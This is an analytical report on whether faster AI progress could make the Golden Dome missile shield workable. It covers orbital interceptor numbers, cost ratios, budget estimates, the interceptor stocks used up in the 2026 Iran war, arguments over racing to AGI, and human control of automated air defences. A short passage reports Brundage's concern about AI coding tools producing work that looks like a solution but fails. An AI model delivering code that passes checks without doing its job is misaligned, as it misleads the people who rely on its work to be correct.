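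| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers per missile are higher than for the Hami field, partly because the society allows for the time an interceptor takes to accelerate and requires at least one to be in range at all times. They are still optimistic, because the society assumes perfectly reliable interceptors and no countermeasures, and leaves out Alaska and the northern parts of the continental United States.

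Burn time matters so much because an interceptor with half the time to fly can reach only half as far, and so covers a quarter of the area. Stopping ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one if North Korea launches them almost together. After about 200 seconds, other satellites have moved into position, and the defence can treat the next missile as a new attack.

The 30-second column contains the best evidence that decision time limits a shield. Against ten Hwasong-18s, a system that fired at once would need 20,000 fewer satellites than one that took 30 seconds to decide, but it would still need 16,000.

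Lair and colleagues also tested the effect of faster detection and tracking. If interceptors could start 15 seconds after launch instead of 45, the constellation for Hami would shrink from about 33,000 to 23,000, and its initial cost would fall from $142 billion to $99 billion. For a missile that burned for only 100 seconds, the same change would cut the number by 58%. For Russia's heavy Sarmat missile, the cut would be only 17%, on the generous assumption that an interception is still useful up to 100 seconds after the engines stop.

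Software alone probably could not save all 30 seconds. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the missile to climb above the clouds, where satellites can see its exhaust. At most, software could eliminate the 15 seconds that sensors then need to work out a solid-fuelled missile's path. That would cut the Hami constellation to about 27,000 satellites and save some $24 billion, but an attacker could cancel that saving with a missile that burned for 15 seconds less.

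### From Brilliant Pebbles to the new prototypes

Golden Dome's orbital interceptors closely resemble Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Each "pebble" would have been a small interceptor inside a satellite "life jacket" that supplied power, protection and data from its own sensors, so it would not have needed separate satellites to point it at a missile. The first phase called for 4,600 pebbles. A 1991 government audit put the cost at $6.4 billion, or about $3.4 million per pebble in today's money. The Clinton administration cancelled the programme in 1993.

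The estimates behind Brilliant Pebbles were optimistic. Canavan and Teller assumed the defence would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18, the missile that Sarmat is replacing. Lair and colleagues used Russian data on a space rocket that has the same first two stages as the SS-18. They calculate that the missile burns for about 250 seconds and has released most of its warheads 100 seconds later. By their model, a window of about 350 seconds would require about three times as many interceptors as one of 600 seconds, and hitting the missile before its engines stopped would require more than six times as many.

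Weight was another problem. A pebble was supposed to reach 6 km/s and weigh about 45 kg, with a life jacket that added at most another 45 kg. Lair and colleagues, following the physicist David Wright, estimated that a satellite with an interceptor that fast would weigh 1,835 kg, and that even one with a 4 km/s interceptor would weigh 715 kg. Launching such loads is now much cheaper than in 1993, which is the main reason the idea has returned.

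In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to develop prototypes. Late in the year, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the contest. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems lost their places in the group developing software to control the armed satellites, according to The Insider. Firefly Aerospace and Booz Allen Hamilton lost theirs in the group working on launching an interceptor from a spacecraft. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly are among those still competing.

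Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* implies that SpaceX has left the interceptor competition altogether, but UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* reports that it lost only the software part and is still competing on hardware. Both articles say SpaceX will keep building two military satellite networks and other software for Golden Dome.

The Pentagon dropped the companies because they did poorly at the first checkpoint, which tested components such as early software and propulsion. Passing the earlier ground tests evidently did not guarantee a place in the next round. Three of the five fell short on software, so controlling thousands of armed satellites is probably a difficult software problem. It is unclear whether the companies' software was too slow, unreliable or flawed in some other way.

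Booz Allen proposed a system of 2,000 small interceptors for about $25 billion. By the American Physical Society's figures, that many could defend against five Hwasong-15s launched together, or a single Hwasong-18, if the defence took no time to decide. Wright thinks the proposed satellites, at 40 to 80 kg, are far too light to work.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If the attacker adds a missile for $20 million and the defender has to spend $60 million to stop it, the ratio is 3 to 1. When the ratio is above 1, an attacker with the same budget can add missiles faster than the defender can add the means to stop them.

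The American Physical Society puts the cost of one more ICBM at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. Firing four or five ground-based GMD interceptors at its warhead costs $280 million to $350 million, or 14 to 18 times as much. If the missile also carries five convincing decoys, the defender has six objects to shoot at, and the cost rises to between 84 and 105 times that of the missile.

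Perfect discrimination would bring the ratio back down to between 14 to 1 and 18 to 1. No likely improvement in the rocket itself could reduce it as much. If AI also made three shots enough, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. To reach 1 to 1 with four shots, an interceptor would have to cost $5 million. The Pentagon's next GMD interceptor will instead be more expensive, at more than half a billion dollars each including development costs.

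The cost ratio is far worse for interceptors in orbit, because each additional missile in a salvo requires hundreds more of them. The American Physical Society estimates an initial cost of $100 billion to $180 billion for the 5,500 interceptors needed to counter ten Hwasong-15s. That is $10 billion to $18 billion per missile, or 500 to 900 times the missile's own cost. The society rounds this to 1,000 and says its conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high.

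Space hardware may become that much cheaper. Lair and colleagues assume an interceptor price of only $1.3 million, which they expect nobody to achieve, plus the current commercial launch price. Their constellation for Hami, with interceptors starting 30 seconds after a missile's launch, then costs $118 billion, or about $1.1 billion per Chinese missile. That is still more than 50 times the $20 million assumed for the missile, its silo and its warhead together. If those cost China $100 million instead, the ratio would be about 11 to 1, before counting replacements for the fifth of the satellites that would fall out of orbit or fail each year.

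A bad ratio doesn't always make a defence a bad purchase. The United States is much richer than North Korea, and four GMD interceptors for each of North Korea's projected 50 ICBMs would cost $14 billion, which is little compared with the loss of a city. The ratio matters most in a long competition with a country that can afford to keep building, as China can. It also applies to missiles launched together from the same region, while a missile based on the far side of the world would mostly face satellites the defender had already bought.

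### $185 billion or $1.2 trillion

The programme's cost estimate and the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein's $185 billion is the cost of deploying Golden Dome over ten years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). CBO's estimate, in 2026 dollars, covers developing, deploying and operating a shield for 20 years. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so CBO priced a hypothetical system that would meet the requirements of Trump's order.

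CBO's system includes satellites that track missiles, more interceptor sites on the ground, and regional defences that give the whole country some protection in the terminal phase. But 7,800 interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of the $1.191 trillion cost and could fire two shots at each of ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Each interceptor would last about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades would take roughly 30,000.

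At CBO's average price of $22 million, the first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion. That would leave almost nothing in Guetlein's budget for radars, ground interceptors or software. CBO therefore suspects that the Pentagon is planning a more limited system or expects other accounts to pay for part of it. For example, the Army and Navy could buy interceptors with their own missile budgets.

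NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein gave Congress a different explanation. He said outside groups take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", whereas Golden Dome is being designed to be affordable. Low satellite prices could justify some of his confidence. At the prices Lair and colleagues assume, a 4 km/s interceptor and its launch cost about $4.3 million, and CBO's first 7,800 satellites would cost only $34 billion. But the existing kill vehicle on GMD cost about $60 million in today's money, and a complete SM-3 Block IIA, the Navy's most advanced missile-defence interceptor, costs $27 million to $30 million.

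Cheaper launches would do little to lower CBO's figure. CBO already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, compared with about $4,200 for a commercial Falcon 9 today, and at the assumed price launches make up less than 5% of the cost of the orbital interceptors. Faster decisions might not lower the figure either. Lair and colleagues infer from the size of CBO's constellation that CBO assumes interceptors are fired about 15 seconds after an enemy missile launches. If so, the $1.2 trillion already includes the benefit of almost automatic firing. AI could still lower the total if it helped companies engineer and manufacture cheaper satellites.

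According to Defense One (2026), CBO's system would cost $448 billion over 20 years without the orbital interceptors, but it would no longer meet the requirements of Trump's order. Guetlein has left open the option of omitting them by promising not to put the boost-phase interceptors into production unless they are affordable. In August he said, "We cannot protect this nation and bankrupt it at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Guetlein On Golden Dome*).

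Other estimates vary even more. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, projects a cost of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on assumptions about orbital interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Even the shield CBO priced would not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. CBO expects that either country could overwhelm it with existing missiles, and might build more to be sure.

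### What recent wars used up

Iran's attacks on Israel show that defences can stop many conventional missiles when they have enough interceptors. Iran first attacked in April 2024, then fired about 200 missiles on 1 October 2024. Israel said it intercepted many of these but acknowledged hits on air bases. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, and Israel's defence ministry put its interception rate at 86%.

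A government's figure for its own defences deserves some caution, and any interception rate depends on which missiles it counts. The American Physical Society's estimate of 60 to 80% for April 2024 excludes the half of Iran's missiles that failed by themselves. With those included, the estimate falls to 30 to 40%. A defence may also ignore missiles that are going to land in empty fields, which lowers the rate for all launches but does no harm.

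An interception rate of 86% saves many lives in a conventional missile attack, but it would let through about 14 of 100 nuclear warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that Israel's results are no evidence that Golden Dome would work. That is largely right for ICBMs, which are faster and can use decoys in space, but the results support buying defences for bases and cities within range of Iran.

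The 2026 war, which began on 28 February, tested how long such a defence can last. American forces used Patriot and THAAD interceptors to protect themselves, Israel and partners in the region from Iranian missiles. The stocks left afterwards reveal more about a shield's limits than the share of missiles stopped. The think tank CSIS estimates that the Pentagon's stock of these interceptors fell from almost 2,800 before the war to about 1,100 at the end of July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). *US Missile Reserves "Severely Depleted" in Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that fewer than 827 Patriots and 278 THAADs remained.

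Officials gave journalists a different breakdown from CSIS, which estimates that the military used roughly 40% of its THAADs and 65% of its Patriots. In *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026), two sources familiar with the Pentagon's inventory put the figures at nearly 80% of THAADs and about half of Patriots. Applied to CSIS's pre-war stocks of 452 THAADs and 2,200 Patriots, the officials' percentages would leave about 90 THAADs and 1,100 Patriots. The two accounts therefore nearly agree on the total number of interceptors left but disagree about how many are THAADs, which have the longer range.

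American commanders have been behaving as if interceptors are in short supply. For much of August they did not use their most advanced ones when Iran attacked oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, though they reportedly did use Patriots when Iran fired at American bases in Jordan soon afterwards. The Pentagon says it has everything it needs. Trump said in July that the country had "far more than we need", but conceded in August that some types were "a little bit tighter".

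According to Cohen and colleagues, several Gulf states that rely on American air defences acknowledged that the shortage could hinder their own ability to stop Iranian missiles and drones. At the start of August, Trump called off a large strike on Iran after Middle Eastern allies told him they feared retaliation against their energy facilities. His military advisers had also warned him about the shrinking stocks.

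Factories will take years to replace the interceptors used in the war. Before it began, they produced about 620 Patriots and 96 THAADs a year. By CSIS's count, American forces used at least two years' production of Patriots and nearly two years' of THAADs in five months. If the officials are right about THAAD use, replacing the THAADs would take almost four years at the prewar rate. Ari Cicurel of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America estimates that reaching the stocks the country needs could take 3.5 to 6 years, according to Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026).

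None of these figures measures AI's contribution. Satellites detected Iranian launches in real time, but they could do that before the recent advances in AI. Iron Dome saves interceptors by calculating where each rocket will land and ignoring those that will miss, which is mostly physics. A higher interception rate could come from better software, a better interceptor, or enemy missiles breaking up. Crediting AI with any of the improvement would require replaying the same recorded attacks with the old software and the new.

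AI might still have made the stocks last longer if it had given crews time for shoot-look-shoot, which means firing one interceptor and then a second only if the first misses. At a kill probability of 0.7, that tactic destroys as many missiles as firing two interceptors at each, but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two. By CSIS's count, American forces used about 1,550 Patriot and THAAD interceptors. If they fired all of them in pairs, shoot-look-shoot would have saved about 540, or nine months of pre-war production. The real saving would have been smaller, because crews often have no time for a second shot and some probably fired single interceptors already.

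## Whether faster progress in general AI strengthens the shield

Classifying targets better, choosing interceptors faster and checking the result of each shot mostly require narrow AI systems, good data and more sensors. The case for accelerating general AI therefore depends on the next models improving the shield in ways that narrow systems can't, or making it so cheap to build that interceptors are no longer scarce.

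Faster progress in general AI could strengthen missile defence in four ways. Crews could consult a model during an attack, and programmers could use it to write and connect the defence's software. Engineers could use it to design cheaper hardware, and manufacturers could use it to produce that hardware in greater numbers. Each of these uses could strengthen the defence more than the one before it, but would also take longer to do so.

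### Four routes to a better defence

The evidence is weakest for using general AI during an attack. Autenrieb and Ostermann's language model assigned interceptors only in a simulation, and the colonel in charge of the Air Force's DASH experiments said none of the AI tools was ready for operational use. Installing a model on a military network might take months, but proving it reliable enough to influence shots would probably take years of trials. The defence would also need sensors and data links that survive the attack, and rules about who may act on the model's advice. The benefit is modest because computation already takes only about two seconds, far less than the interceptor's flight.

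The best-supported way for general AI progress to strengthen the shield is by speeding up the writing of software. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Sceptics replied that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster. Either way, Golden Dome has plenty of suitable work. Its first stage, due by 2028, mainly connects existing systems, and three of the five companies that lost places in the contest for orbital interceptors fell short on software. A stronger model could plausibly save months on this work, but the programmers still need access to secret interfaces, real radars and launchers to test against, and agreement among the services on a data format.

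For engineering and research, the evidence is thinner. Models have made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and AI companies are training them in electrical engineering and three-dimensional design. Physical experiments limit how much this can speed up a weapons programme. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

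1 / ((1 - *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a new interceptor takes six years to develop, with three years spent on design and analysis and three on building and flying prototypes. Doing the design and analysis ten times faster would cut the total to 3.3 years, and even doing them instantly would still leave the three years of prototype work.

Better manufacturing would strengthen the shield most, but it is also where a general AI model has the least direct influence. Rocket Lab, which builds small rockets, had to replace a tank for its new Neutron rocket because of a defect introduced by hand. Its chief executive told Via Satellite (2026) that it is making the new tank on an automated machine so that the defect can't recur. This is ordinary factory automation, and it required buying a machine. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International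 Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even a brilliant AI-designed weapon needs "factories, production processes, and a thousand tiny policy decisions". Restocking the interceptors fired in the 2026 war could take 3.5 to 6 years, even though their designs already exist.

### Pimpale's cost argument

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most direct argument that general AI could solve the cost problem. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. Pimpale warns that a country with this advantage could attempt a disarming first strike, but the same savings would also help any country that wanted to build a shield.

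Pimpale illustrates the idea with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The defender spends $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, so it loses a long competition. If the defender has a large lead in AI and the price of its interceptor falls to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents for every $1, and the attacker no longer gains by building more missiles.

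However, the example requires a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million and the cost ratio to 1 to 1, if one interceptor is enough for each missile.

Real prices give a similar result. If GMD interceptors became ten times cheaper, the cost ratio would fall from 14–18:1 to 1.4–1.8:1. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* forecasts an even cheaper interceptor, at about $3 million. Four or five of those would cost $12 million to $15 million, less than the $20 million ICBM they would have to stop.

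But each GMD interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million, and Pimpale expects AI to do little to lower that cost because most of it is manual labour and materials. With a silo for every interceptor, the ratio goes back up to between 4.8 and 6 to 1. To avoid this, Pimpale proposes grouping the interceptors in batteries. Even if the silos were free, five convincing decoys would raise the ratio to between 3.6 and 4.5 to 1, so a defence with cheap interceptors would still need to tell warheads from decoys.

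Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit could cost about $20 billion. Half of that is for launching a tonne per interceptor at $100 per kilogram, a price that depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket becoming cheaply reusable. At the $500 per kilogram that the Congressional Budget Office assumes, launches alone would cost $50 billion. The other $10 billion is for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, equivalent to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each today, but the 1991 audit put the figure at about $3.4 million. Even at the $1.3 million that Lair and colleagues consider unachievably low, 100,000 interceptors would cost $130 billion before launch.

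Sherman (2025) reports in *Griffin* that Todd Harrison's cost estimates for such constellations run from tens of billions of dollars to several trillion. Pimpale's figure is near the bottom of that range, but it covers only a defence against the few dozen warheads that would survive a first strike. Pimpale calls stopping a fully intact arsenal "implausible", and a country that does not plan to strike first would have to defend against one.

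### What the company accounts show

Pimpale's tenfold figure assumes that aerospace companies mostly pay for intellectual work. One piece of evidence for this is an index of how exposed industries are to AI, which places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile. But the index does not measure savings. Real estate ranks about as high, and that is no reason to expect houses to become ten times cheaper.

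The accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, are better evidence. By Pimpale's reading, the companies put 28 to 48% of their spending into research and development, and another 21 to 22% into administration, sales and legal work. The remaining 31 to 51% is "cost of revenues", which covers building and launching what they sell. The 51% figure fits Rocket Lab's 2024 accounts, for which edgar.tools lists $320 million in cost of revenues and $174 million in research.

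If AI made all research and administration free, spending would fall to 51% of its present level at one company and 31% at the other, a two- to threefold reduction. For a tenfold reduction, the first would also have to cut its cost of revenues by about 80%, and the second by about 68%. That is hard because cost of revenues includes welding, assembly, launch operations and purchased materials as well as engineering work. The accounts Pimpale uses don't show materials, launch and testing separately, but if physical work and materials that AI cannot make cheaper come to just 20% of present spending, total spending can't fall more than fivefold.

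Research isn't all brainwork either. Pimpale acknowledges that the research budget pays for propellant, test facilities and hardware.

Pimpale reasonably replies that AI could lower costs at component suppliers too, and that larger orders would lower them further. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and qualification testing, spread over few units. The argument is strongest for specialised electronics and less convincing for propellant and rocket casings. A new component also still has to go through physical tests, even if AI writes the test plan quickly.

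One step in the forecast of a $3 million interceptor appears to be mistaken. Pimpale uses Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket as a stand-in for the interceptor's booster and puts its cost at $5.7 million per launch. Pimpale argues that AI could bring a booster down to $1 million or $2 million, partly because the $5.7 million includes research on future rockets. But Rocket Lab reports research separately. Its launch services cost $117.8 million in 2025, when it flew 21 missions, or $5.6 million per mission excluding research. Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from parts, labour and launch operations.

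Past experience also gives reason for doubt. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* contrasts commercial technology, which has become better and cheaper, with American fighter aircraft, whose prices rose enormously. Computer-aided design and cheaper computing did not stop the rise, probably in part because governments use such savings to buy more performance.

The Pentagon could choose to take the savings as lower prices instead. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* reports that the Missile Defense Agency is looking for a low-cost interceptor with a range of 100 to 300 km, made from commercial parts, and will accept reduced performance in return. Four or five of these would be fired at a target instead of two expensive ones. Four cheap interceptors with a kill probability of 0.45 each do about as well as two with 0.7, so they are the better purchase if each costs less than half as much. Modern War Institute's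 *The Indispensable Interceptor* objects that reliability matters more than cost in air defence, since a single failure can be disastrous. This risk is a reason to test the cheap interceptors thoroughly, particularly for flaws they all share.

This programme does not depend on AI, and only part of Pimpale's saving does. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build a GMD interceptor for perhaps a quarter of the current price. A fall from $70 million to $3 million is a factor of about 23, so changing the supplier would account for a factor of four and AI for the remaining factor of about six.

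AI could plausibly cut costs by a factor of two or three if it takes over most of the office work. For GMD, a threefold cut would lower the cost ratio to about 5 or 6 to 1. That could make a limited defence against North Korea much more affordable, but it would not let the United States outbuild China.

### What attackers gain from the same models

The reversal in Pimpale's example also requires the attacker's costs to stay where they are. If AI divides the defender's costs by *d* and the attacker's by *a*, then

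new ratio = old ratio × *a*/*d*

If GMD's interceptors become ten times cheaper and the attacker's missiles become three times cheaper, the cost ratio is between 4.2 and 5.4 to 1. If both become ten times cheaper, the ratio does not change. Pimpale expects even Russia, which has no significant AI industry, to use openly available models a few years behind the best, so *a*, the factor by which the attacker's costs fall, is unlikely to stay at 1.

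Attackers would also get better missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could improve warhead guidance relatively easily, since much of the work is signal processing and onboard software. Better guidance makes each warhead that gets through more destructive, although it does not help missiles get past interceptors. The Iranian warheads that got through in April 2024 did little damage, but more accurate ones might have crippled an air base even at the same interception rate.

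Planning software like Gaudet and colleagues' program could coordinate launches from many sites so that the missiles arrive together. The defence would then have less time for each missile and could run out of interceptors within reach. Decoy designers could also find out cheaply which decoys look most like a warhead by using the same kinds of simulator that defenders use to train classifiers.

Defenders also have some advantages. They can put new software into interceptors they already own, whereas an attacker who wants heavier or more realistic decoys has to build and load them. The attacker doesn't know exactly which features the classifier uses, and may not learn that its decoys fail until the war. The defender may also be much richer than the attacker.

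The forum post *Will nuclear ICBMs in their current form be obsolete soon?* argues that better sensing might let terminal defence rely on cheap interceptors, at around $400,000 each instead of $5 million. The United States or China could then defend every city and silo with about 100,000 of them, for $40 billion. The post predicts that this advantage would last only until rivals have enough hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles, which can outmanoeuvre cheap interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues instead that even with superintelligence, defending against a large arsenal would be impossibly expensive without a huge rise in industrial output.

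The premise that faster progress in general AI helps the defender more than the attacker is plausible for a rich country facing a small arsenal of ballistic missiles. It is much weaker between countries with comparable AI and industry.

### How long a lead must last

A lead in AI is useful for a shield only if the shield is ready before the rival has an answer to it. Let *B* be the time needed to build the shield, *L* the lead in AI, and *R* the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure once its AI has caught up. The period of advantage is

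*L* + *R* - *B*

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and the construction time at three to five years. If China needed two years to develop a countermeasure after catching up, it would have one after 31 months, at least five months before the shield was finished. The lead would have to be three years for a shield that takes four years to build to give the United States a year's advantage. China could also start on its countermeasure before it caught up, because nobody can hide thousands of interceptors going into orbit.

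A short lead could be worth having for software upgrades to existing defences, but not for a new constellation. If a better classifier takes three months to install and the rival needs a year to redesign its decoys, a seven-month lead gives the defender 16 months of advantage.

Pimpale answers that leads may grow, because better models help to build their successors and the leader can respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent it. That is possible, and METR's finding makes it more credible. But if AI progress doubles in speed while factories build no faster, a seven-month lead contains twice as much AI progress and still ends before the shield is ready. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if AI improves military capability gradually, rivals can keep pace, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap.

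A rival can also shorten the lead by stealing a model. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, cites RAND experts who think the leading companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers. If a race leaves no time for security, the leader could lose its advantage to theft.

### The costs of going fast

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can reason and plan across many fields, could make the world safer. Kreps sees the period before AGI arrives as the most dangerous, because governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend and so assume the worst. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Once AGI exists, it could help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade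 or a deployment.

The argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress. Kreps assumes they can do this through test results, computing use and similar signs, but admits that each has a reason to hide its work while others reveal theirs. The assumption fits missile defence badly, because a rival can count satellites but can't see how well a classifier recognises decoys, and the defender has strong reasons to keep that secret. Even with faster AI, the rival would spend several more years unsure how well the half-built shield worked.

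Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because companies under pressure skip precautions. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage also points to coding tools that produced something that looked like a solution but didn't solve the problem.

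That last example is especially worrying for a shield. Users of a commercial coding tool report its mistakes every day, but GMD has had only 20 interception tests since 1999. Code that passed its checks without doing its job could go unnoticed until a real attack. Brundage's evidence comes from commercial products, and the Pentagon may test more strictly. Still, that evidence is about things companies have already done, while the benefits Kreps describes depend on a degree of openness that doesn't yet exist.

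Whether a country should race also depends on what it expects others to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, even though both sides would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The paper rejects this view because it leaves out catastrophic risks that would hit the winner too. If those risks lower the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, each side does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A missile shield makes racing alone more attractive only if it would be ready before rivals could respond.

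In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei suggests slowing AI development through legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and the government could block unsafe models. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

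WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump had already dismissed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". It adds that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call. Writing in Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to rules that ignore national security. Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

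The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a practical problem with Amodei's earlier essay, which also sought limits on self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but outside observers can't tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, but thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

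Pacing would do little harm to missile defence in the near term. A 90-day wait is 5 to 8% of the time Pimpale allows for building a shield, though waits for four successive models would add up to nearly a year. The proposed wait applies to using a model to develop more advanced AI, so engineers could still use the same model to design an interceptor. A classifier for radar tracks is a small, narrow system that the rules probably wouldn't cover. The harm would be greater if the shield needed a sudden leap in general AI, but so would the dangers that Amodei wants time to deal with.

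### Speeding up only the defence

A middle position is to speed up protective technology and let the rest come more slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into advice that governments and funders should try to get risk-reducing technologies first, since technologies affect one another's risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a related idea in 2023 as defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". Buterin wants faster progress on tools that make people harder to attack, such as vaccines, secure software and resilient infrastructure, preferably without concentrating power.

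Buterin's essay counts anti-missile systems among defensive technologies, but suggests that resilient infrastructure is more neglected, because many of the deaths in a nuclear war would come from the collapse of supplies. Food stores and a robust power grid also help people survive attacks that interceptors cannot stop, and they do not depend on telling warheads from decoys.

Whether a project counts as defensive depends on what else it makes possible. A battery that shoots down rockets over a town is close to purely defensive, because its short-range interceptors give rivals little reason to fear for their nuclear forces. Software that helps the battery use fewer interceptors counts as defensive for the same reason, although the government may take more risks elsewhere because its towns are safer.

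A shield over a nuclear-armed country is harder to classify. It protects people from attack, but it could also protect a government from retaliation after it strikes first, as Pimpale's scenario assumes. The technology also has offensive uses. Interceptors and missiles share rocket motors and guidance, and a simulator good enough to train a classifier can also be used to improve decoys.

Faster progress in general models is the poorest fit for defensive acceleration, since the same model can help design an interceptor, a missile or a cyberattack. If one use in missile defence were enough to qualify, almost any technology would. Paying for test flights of American decoys past American sensors, common data formats and cheap short-range interceptors would speed up the defence much more selectively, and all of these projects could start without a stronger general model.

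## Firing at the wrong target: automation and human supervision

Cheap short-range interceptors and better software to run them are among the easiest parts of missile defence to justify accelerating. The interceptors are also the weapons most likely to hit a friendly aircraft, because they are fired into airspace shared with airliners and allied jets. Armed forces have run highly automated air defences since the 1980s, and several have shot down the wrong aircraft. In most of the best-known cases, a person fired or approved the shot.

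### Three modes of control

The modes differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing. When a person has to approve each shot, the system doesn't fire. Under supervised autonomy, it fires unless the operator stops it. In the unsupervised mode, it fires with nobody watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that soldiers describe these modes as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

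The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls the corresponding weapons semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the software may find, track and rank targets and time the shots, provided an operator selects the targets. The operator need not approve shots one at a time and may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An officer who pressed one button to approve intercepting a whole salvo of 12 missiles would arguably still be selecting the targets. Approving "any ballistic missile" in advance would not count, because that is a type of target rather than a specific group.

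People often use these terms interchangeably. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy a weapon. One weapon can also have several modes. A Patriot battery can wait for its crew to approve a shot or fire automatically, so the mode the crew has chosen matters as much as the design.

### How a defence picks the wrong object

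Air defences use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise friendly aircraft. An interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break down and crews sometimes load the wrong codes.

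An object's failure to answer a friend-or-foe query is weak evidence that it is hostile, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If transponders had failed on 1% of the sorties, 410 friendly flights would not have replied. Missiles don't reply either, so about 98% of the objects that didn't reply would have been friendly aircraft.

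Software can also misclassify an object because it moves like something else. A jet descending towards a radar can look like a missile that homes in on radars. A classifier that works properly can still be wrong if its data are bad, for example because a sensor points in a slightly different direction from the one its computer uses, or because two linked units give the same track different numbers.

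Bad data contributed to Iranian air defences shooting down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators reported that the crew of a mobile launcher had moved it without realigning its radar, so the directions it showed were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission.

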